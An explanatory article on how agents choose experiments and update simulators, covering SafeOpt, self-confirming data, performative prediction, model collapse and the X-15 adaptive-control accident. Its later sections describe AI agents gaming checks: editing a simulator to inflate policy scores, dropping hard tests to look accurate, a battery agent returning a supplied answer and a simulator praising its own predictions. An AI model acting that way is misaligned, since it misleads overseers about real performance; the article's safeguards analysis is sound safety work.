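The entropy H is 1 bit when two explanations are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected gain from an experiment is H before it minus the average H after it.

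The two flask simulators with energy barriers of 50 and 100 kilojoules per mole fit the measurements at 350 K equally well. Suppose each has a one-half probability of being correct, and the chemist can run the flask at one of four temperatures and measure how much starting material remains after 600 seconds. The measurement is typically off by 7 percentage points. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent records only which simulator's prediction is closer to the measurement.

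| Temperature | Left with lower barrier | Left with higher barrier | Chance of picking the right one | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 74% | 74% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 360 K | 62% | 46% | 87% | 0.4 bits |
| 370 K | 47% | 15% | 99% | 0.9 bits |
| 390 K | 17% | 0% | 89% | 0.5 bits |

The best choice is 370 K, because at 390 K little material remains with either barrier. Measuring sooner would make the hottest run more informative, but the cooling system could fail during that run.

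The calculation covers only the explanations on the list. If the true barrier is 75, about 30% remains at 370 K, almost exactly midway between the two predictions. Chance would then determine which prediction the reading is closer to, and the agent would become 99% sure of a wrong barrier. The agent should therefore keep the reading itself. A reading of 30% is more than two typical errors away from both predictions, which suggests that the list is missing an explanation.

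Information can also be useless. If the agent would run the flask the same way with either barrier, it has no practical reason to find out which one is right.

### When learning competes with performance

Experiments take time and material from the agent's ordinary work. Control engineers call this problem *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and provides information about it. A controller that holds the flask at a constant temperature does its job well but learns almost nothing about other temperatures. Its data may even seem to confirm the simulator's errors, a problem covered in the next section.

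Suppose a plant will make ten more batches. At 350 K, each batch yields 60 grams. At 370 K, all batches would yield 80 grams or all would yield 30, with equal probability, and one batch is enough to find out which. The average at 370 K is 55 grams, so an agent that considers only the next batch will stay at 350 K and make 600 grams in total. If the agent tries 370 K and gets 80 grams, it will stay there and make 800 grams in total. If it gets 30 grams, it will go back to 350 K and make 30 + 9 × 60 = 570 grams. Trying 370 K therefore yields 685 grams on average, 85 more than staying at 350 K.

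With only one batch left, it would not be, so an agent with a short effective horizon has little reason to experiment.

Real problems are rarely this simple to solve, because the agent would have to consider every result each experiment might give and everything it might do afterwards. Engineers usually settle for an approximation, such as adding small variations to the normal commands or setting aside some runs for experiments.

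### SafeOpt's rule for safe tests

The most informative experiment may also be dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method that looks for the best setting while avoiding unsafe tests. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every setting, including untested ones. In the simplest version, the agent may test a setting only if the bottom of this range, called the *lower confidence bound*, is above a safety limit.

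The original version also uses a limit, L, on how quickly safety can change between settings. If ℓ is the lower confidence bound at a setting already classed as safe, the agent may test another setting at a distance d only if

ℓ − L·d ≥ h,

where h is the safety limit.

Suppose the flask must always keep at least 10% of its cooling capacity in reserve, and the reaction uses 20% at 350 K. The true energy barrier is 75, the confidence range is plus or minus 4 percentage points, and the engineer assumes that each extra degree uses at most 6 percentage points of capacity.

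| Test | Spare capacity | Lower bound | Highest setting now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 80% | 76% | 361 K |
| 360 K | 59% | 55% | 367.5 K |
| 367 K | 34% | 30% | 370.3 K |

The rule at first forbids the informative run at 370 K, but allows it after three cooler runs. From the allowed settings that might be the best or might extend the safe region, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest range of uncertainty, which is not always the hottest setting allowed.

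Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt runs only safe tests and eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. It will never find a better setting that lies on the far side of a dangerous region. Berkenkamp (2016) extended SafeOpt to tune robots under several safety limits at once.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof requires a correct value of L and at least one starting setting that is safe. In the flask example, an L of 3 would be ample if the energy barrier were 50. With that L, the rule would allow a test at 372 K immediately after the first run. If the barrier is really 100, the reaction at that temperature needs about one and a half times the cooling available, so the agent would break the safety limit even though it followed the rule exactly.

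The confidence range can be wrong too. In the original proof, it extends √β standard deviations either way, where

β = 2B + 300γ·ln³(t/δ).

Here B limits the function's *norm*, a measure of how large and uneven the function is. The term γ reflects how much the tests could reveal, t is the test number, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With δ = 5% and γ of only 1, √β is already more than 200 by the tenth test. A range that wide would rule out almost every new setting.

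Programmers have therefore used narrower ranges, usually about 2 standard deviations. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of relied on a rule of thumb like this, which voids the guarantee. They offer a proven range that is narrow enough to use, but it still depends on the function's norm, which is hard to work out before the function has been measured.

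According to *PACSBO* (2024), assuming too low a norm can lead to unsafe tests, while too high a norm can make the agent overcautious. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports significant safety violations in numerical experiments with an invalid bound on the norm. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of methods that depend on a norm bound.

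Two methods partly solve this problem. *PACSBO* describes a way to estimate the norm from data. Fiedler and colleagues' LoSBO algorithm doesn't need the norm and bases its safety guarantee on L instead. An engineer can estimate L from physics more easily than the norm, but the estimate can still be wrong, as the flask example shows.

SafeOpt also assumes that a test leaves the system unchanged. This is reasonable for a flask that the chemist cleans and refills, but less so for a catalyst that wears out or a tokamak whose walls change from shot to shot. In those systems, a setting that was safe last week may no longer be safe. A large climate intervention would violate the assumption more seriously, because each test would alter the climate for years.

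## Risks when the simulator learns from the agent that uses it

An agent that chooses its own experiments also determines which of the simulator's errors appear in the data. Suppose recipe A yields 6 grams of product and recipe B yields 9, but the simulator predicts 6 for A and 4 for B, perhaps because the only early run of B used a contaminated solvent. The agent therefore always runs A. Its measurements match the simulator's predictions, so the data never show the error about B, and each run yields 3 grams less than B would have.

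### Data that never contradict the simulator

Collecting more data from runs of A lowers this simulator's average error on the records but doesn't correct its prediction for B. After 1,000 runs of A, that error is almost zero, and the laboratory has missed out on 3 kilograms of product. A single run of B would expose the mistake, because the simulator predicts that B yields 2 grams less than A, when each run of B would actually yield 3 grams more.

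Economists call this situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as a situation in which each player acts in the best way given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can still be wrong, and nothing the players see will correct them. In the laboratory, nature takes the place of the other players, and the simulator's predictions that of the beliefs.

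The loop tends to correct overestimates. If the simulator predicted that B would yield 8 grams and it really yielded 3, the agent would run B, measure 3 and update the simulator. But underestimates remain for anything the agent has stopped trying. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, use the same kind of false belief to explain the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data may not hold when a government changes its policy. However, a government that acts on such a belief will see results that contradict it.

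Penalties for uncertainty, which protect an agent from exploiting its simulator, can make this problem worse. Suppose an ensemble correctly predicts 9 grams for B, but its members typically differ by 4. With λ = 1, B's penalised score is 5, below A's 6. The agent never runs B, so the disagreement never shrinks. The penalty affects only which policy the agent learns when the records are fixed, but it also affects what the simulator can learn when the agent collects the next records itself.

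### When acting on a prediction changes the system

Recipe B yields 9 grams whether or not anyone runs it, but some quantities change when someone acts on a prediction of them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative*. They give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

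A laboratory can have the same problem with a catalyst. Suppose the simulator predicts that each new batch of catalyst will last θ weeks, and the agent runs the reactor harder when θ is higher. This wears out the catalyst faster, so it lasts 12 − 0.5θ weeks. After each batch, the builder resets the prediction to the life just measured. If the first prediction is 12 weeks, the next four are 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25. The predictions eventually settle at 8 weeks, and the catalyst then lasts as long as predicted.

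If the wear is stronger and the life is 12 − 1.2θ, the same procedure fails. Starting from 6 weeks, retraining gives predictions of 4.8, 6.2, 4.5 and then 6.6 weeks, and the swings keep growing. A prediction of about 5.5 weeks would be correct, but retraining moves away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when the model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ the loss, or penalty for error. Each round of retraining chooses

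θ_new = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ′), with Z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so this bound guarantees that the distance shrinks only when ε is below 1. In the catalyst example, ε is 0.5 in the case that settles and 1.2 in the case that doesn't.

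The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions fails, though retraining may still succeed. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses that lack the required curvature, under a slightly different assumption about how the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues need the stricter condition ε < γ/(2β) when samples are limited.

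Sometimes no stable model exists. In one example, every outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so with repeated retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A safety warning could alternate similarly. Suppose a simulator predicts that a hot setting will fail, the agent avoids it, and a month passes without failures. If the builder retrains on that month alone, the new version may predict that the hot setting is safe, and the agent will use it.

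Even a stable model may not be the best one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes stability as an equilibrium in which the decision-maker has no incentive to choose another model, but this holds only when models are compared on data produced by the current one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. A forecast of 83% is too high, since heads then comes up only 77% of the time, but it has a slightly lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

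This theory rests on proofs and a simulated market in which loan applicants adapt to a bank's model. It assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, so, like SafeOpt, it is poorly suited to equipment that wears and to the climate.

### Learners that make their own data easier to predict

The exaggerated coin forecast shows that a learner can gain by changing what it has to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learners start to do this. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

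In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more at once but loses a full point at the next step, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor, γ, to zero, so only the present step counted. The agent therefore had no reason to shape its future conditions and should always have defected. Ordinary training produced this behaviour almost every time.

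The next experiment added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of an agent in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reward and the discount factor hadn't changed, but the selection step favoured copies whose earlier actions had given them better conditions. A short effective horizon inside the training algorithm therefore doesn't protect against this if someone selects among the results over a longer period.

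Cooperation also emerged without the outer selection step. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, again with γ = 0. It tended to repeat its actions, so it usually cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore overestimated the immediate value of cooperating.

A laboratory could create the same incentive by keeping whichever pair of agent and simulator best predicts the results of the experiments that pair runs. Suppose half the runs use an easy recipe, with a typical error of 1 percentage point, and half use a difficult one, with an error of 9. The average is 5. Improving the simulator's chemistry enough to cut the larger error to 7 lowers the average to 4, but dropping the difficult recipe lowers it to 1. Selection would favour the pair that dropped the difficult recipe, even though the laboratory had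 the most left to learn from it.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's preparations benefited the next one to arrive. This *context swapping* brought cooperation close to its normal level in the simple tests, but cooperation still reached 20% with only ten learners and very frequent selection.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed what readers were interested in and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the audience change faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained this way changed the audience more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers had programmed the readers to respond to recommendations, so the experiment shows that selection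 can exploit such an effect but doesn't measure how large the effect would be among real readers.

### Simulators trained on their own output

Simulated runs are useful for training an agent, but they can make the simulator less accurate if it trains on them too. For example, a reactor setting might have a true failure rate of 2% an hour, which the simulator reproduces exactly. If the builder generates 100 independent simulated hours and uses their failure rate in the next version, there is a 13% chance that none of those hours contains a failure. The next version would then predict no failures and generate none, so later versions built the same way would not predict any either.

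If failures survive the first round, their rate still drifts by chance. The rate stays at 2% on average across many series of rounds, but each series eventually ends at either 0% or 100%, and 98% end at 0%. Rare events, which in a laboratory are often the dangerous ones, are the most likely to disappear.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost part of the original distribution or degraded in other ways, known as *model collapse*. It also cites work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised this repeated training. This evidence comes from generative models, and the reactor only illustrates how the same thing could happen to a physical simulator.

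Adding 100 real hours at the same setting in every round would very probably restore the failures, since the chance of seeing none in two rounds is under 2%. But if the agent avoids that setting, it will collect no real data there. Fresh data therefore prevent this kind of degradation only if someone also deals with self-confirming data.

Labelling every record as real or simulated is an easy precaution, although the boundary isn't always clear. The live rotation profiles at DIII-D, for example, are a neural network's estimates based on measurements. If engineers trained a simulator on such estimates, it could learn the network's errors as if they were physics. They should keep the raw sensor readings so they can recompute the estimates later.

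### Using one simulator for training and testing

When the same simulator trains and tests a policy, the test has the same errors that the policy learned to exploit. In the reactor example from the discussion of model exploitation, the fast setting was worth 50.3 in the simulator and 33.6 in reality. A test in that simulator would give 50.3 again, and repeating it thousands of times would make the average more precise without bringing it closer to 33.6.

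*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* argues that accurate prediction is necessary for efficient planning but not sufficient for safe planning, which depends on whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

A simulator that changes between rounds creates a further problem, because scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. Suppose the score rises from 50 to 60 after one round in which both the policy and the simulator changed. Running both policies in both versions might give these results:

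| | Old simulator | New simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 50 | 58 |
| New policy | 51 | 60 |

The old policy gains 8 points just from the change of simulator, so at most 2 of the 10 points reflect a better policy. This comparison can't show which version of the simulator is closer to reality, which would require running both policies on the real system.

Zong and colleagues recommend similar checks for co-evolving systems, including matches against earlier versions and evaluators that take no part in training. They warn that a higher success rate can hide "exploitative behavior". Model exploitation is well documented, as with the vanishing fireballs in *Doom* and the box that jumped into a robot's hand. The concern that repeated retraining will conceal it in a laboratory is so far based on reasoning about how the loop works.

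### A precedent from the X-15

Control engineers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s, because an adaptive controller adjusts itself using data that its own actions produce. One of the first such controllers flew on the third X-15, an American rocket plane. The controller adjusted its *gain*, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded when the plane's rotation differed from the pilot's command. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and lowered it if the oscillation grew too large. Its designers therefore did not need an accurate model of the aircraft.

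The system worked well on most of its 65 flights. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s. They rated it better in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect. NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

But the absence of oscillation didn't always mean the gain was safe. The mechanical linkages had some slack, so small movements did not reach the control surfaces. During smooth flight, the gain could drift above the safe level without causing oscillation until the aircraft met a disturbance large enough to take up the slack. This is the closest physical example here to self-confirming data, since quiet flight produced no evidence that the gain was too high.

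Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the rapid oscillation that the system monitored as a warning, so the system raised the gain further. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

Michael Adams died in this aircraft on 15 November 1967. According to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, an electric arc in an experiment disturbed the plane's systems one minute after launch. The plane later went into a spin and recovered after three turns. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and 17 seconds later the plane began to break up.

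NASA's 1971 report attributes the break-up to aircraft motions that continued after the spin because the controls could no longer damp them, while Barshi and colleagues attribute it to loads from the oscillating control surfaces. Although they differ slightly on the final cause, both accounts give the adaptive system a central role. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used a detailed simulation of the plane and its original controller to reproduce the circumstances behind the aircraft's behaviour.

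The adaptive system was only one of several causes. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also describe electrical and instrument failures that affected the decisions of the pilot, Adams. They conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, but he was under an extremely high workload.

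As of 2014, the X-15 accident was the only one to have killed the crew of an aircraft or spacecraft with adaptive flight control, according to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. Engineers did not abandon adaptive control, and NASA says in *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* that the adaptive system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's.

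In 1985, Charles Rohrs and colleagues published an influential analysis of how adaptive controllers with proofs of stability could fail. The proofs assumed that the designer's model had the right structure, but the analysis showed that a small, fast lag missing from the model could invalidate them. With such a lag, some commands or a small persistent disturbance could drive up the controller's gain until the system became unstable.

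The flask shows how this can happen. Its controller applies cooling of k times the thermometer reading, where the reading is the deviation from the target temperature. After each minute, the controller adapts:

k_new = k + 0.02 × (reading)².

If the thermometer has random errors of about 0.5 °C, the squared reading averages at least 0.25, even when the temperature is perfect. The gain k therefore rises by at least 0.005 a minute on average, and goes from 0.5 to 1 within about 100 minutes. In a simulator with no delay, any k between 0.2 and 2.2 is stable. But if the real reading arrives a minute late, the flask becomes unstable when k exceeds 1, and the growing temperature swings raise k even faster.

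A common remedy for drift is a *dead zone*, which stops adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise. Builders can apply the same rule to simulators by changing a parameter only when the mismatch exceeds the measurement error. However, a dead zone that is too wide leaves small, real errors uncorrected, and a persistent disturbance larger than expected will still cause drift.

### Agents that write or approve simulator changes

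Unlike the X-15's system, which could change only its gains, an agent that writes code can change any part of a simulator. If its reward depends on how well its policy scores, editing the simulator may be the easiest way to increase that reward. Changing the reactor's failure rate from 1% to zero would raise the fast setting's score from 50.3 to 100, but its real value would still be 33.6. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a program that tries many edits and keeps those with the highest policy scores would select this one.

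Rewarding the agent for matching measurements helps, but an agent that also chooses the measurements can avoid the ones its simulator would get wrong. Approval by a second agent adds little if both agents use the same language model, because they may share the same mistakes about chemistry. Song and colleagues' EvoSim accepts model changes in a separate step and keeps the old model if no candidate passes, but EvoSim's own research plan specifies the evaluation procedures.

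AI systems have exploited weak checks. The battery agent returned a supplied answer, and the Qwen simulator praised its own predictions. Neither case involved an agent altering a simulator to make its own policy look better, so that risk remains a plausible extrapolation.

The most autonomous systems would also revise the rules of the process, including the criteria for judging improvement. Zong and colleagues call this *meta co-evolution* and warn that such a system may alter "which behaviors are rewarded and preserved". They found little work that meets their definition, so this concern is mostly about future systems.

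### Safeguards for simulator updates

A *frozen reference simulator* is a copy that no update can change. Running every new policy in it shows whether an apparent improvement depends on recent changes to the main simulator, which helps guard against contaminated testing and agent-written edits. But a frozen copy preserves old mistakes. A frozen version of the recipe simulator would keep scoring B at 4 grams, and developers who relied on it would reject the agent's best possible discovery. The copy also becomes outdated as equipment wears, and if developers use it to choose between many policies, they will gradually select policies that benefit from its errors. They should therefore use it to identify questions about a new policy, not as the only basis for deciding whether to use that policy.

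The best protection against self-confirming data is for someone other than the agent to choose some of the real tests. Testing what the agent has stopped trying, such as recipe B, or settings where two simulators disagree, is usually more efficient than testing at random. If the simulator is wrong in 5% of the possible conditions, it takes about 60 random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting one of them. The results should stay out of training until they have been used to test the simulator. These tests use up material and can be dangerous, and a safety rule such as SafeOpt's may exclude the most informative ones. An outside chemist choosing the tests may also share the agent's assumptions.

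Engineers can limit the damage from a bad update by saving each version of the simulator with its data and settings, so that they can return to an earlier one. They should decide in advance which results will trigger a return. Suppose version 7 introduced a fault that nobody noticed until version 12. Returning to version 6 removes the fault from the simulator, but engineers must also replace the policies trained since then and discard the simulated records from the faulty versions. The real measurements are still valid, although the fault influenced what the agent chose to measure. If acting on predictions has changed the real system, version 6 may no longer describe it.

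A rollback can also come too late. On the X-15, 17 seconds passed between oscillation and break-up. A fast system needs an automatic fallback, because a person may be too busy to use the switch.

*Separate approval* means that the agent proposing a change cannot approve it or choose the tests used to judge it. Chu and colleagues likewise expect a system that revises its own world model to validate each update before the next deployment. A useless revision can still get through if the agent submits enough of them. If each has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the reviewer could lower each test's false-pass rate to about 0.26% or use new measurements each time. Human reviewers may also approve changes too readily when they see many and most have been harmless.

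After each approved update, the policy should go through staged deployment again, because retraining may have changed it in ways that the earlier trials didn't cover. This applies even to small updates, though teams will be tempted to skip the step for those because it takes time. A small change in the simulator can lead to a very different policy, as when a change of one percentage point in the reactor's failure rate reversed the choice of setting.

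Limits on irreversible actions protect against the errors that all the other safeguards miss. The limits should be in hardware or software that the agent can't alter, such as a valve that cuts the heating at a fixed temperature. But someone has to know in advance which actions are irreversible, and for a new reaction that judgement may depend on the same simulator. Strict limits also prevent some experiments that would correct the simulator. If recipe B needs a temperature above the limit, the laboratory will stay with recipe A and its 6 grams, which may be reasonable if it avoids an explosion.

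Zong and colleagues say that co-evolving systems need safeguards such as rollback, monitoring and points for human intervention, but acknowledge that they have not developed concrete protocols. Several of these safeguards are weak or unavailable for the climate. An independent group can run a frozen model or reject an update, but restoring an earlier version of the simulator would not undo an intervention based on the faulty one.
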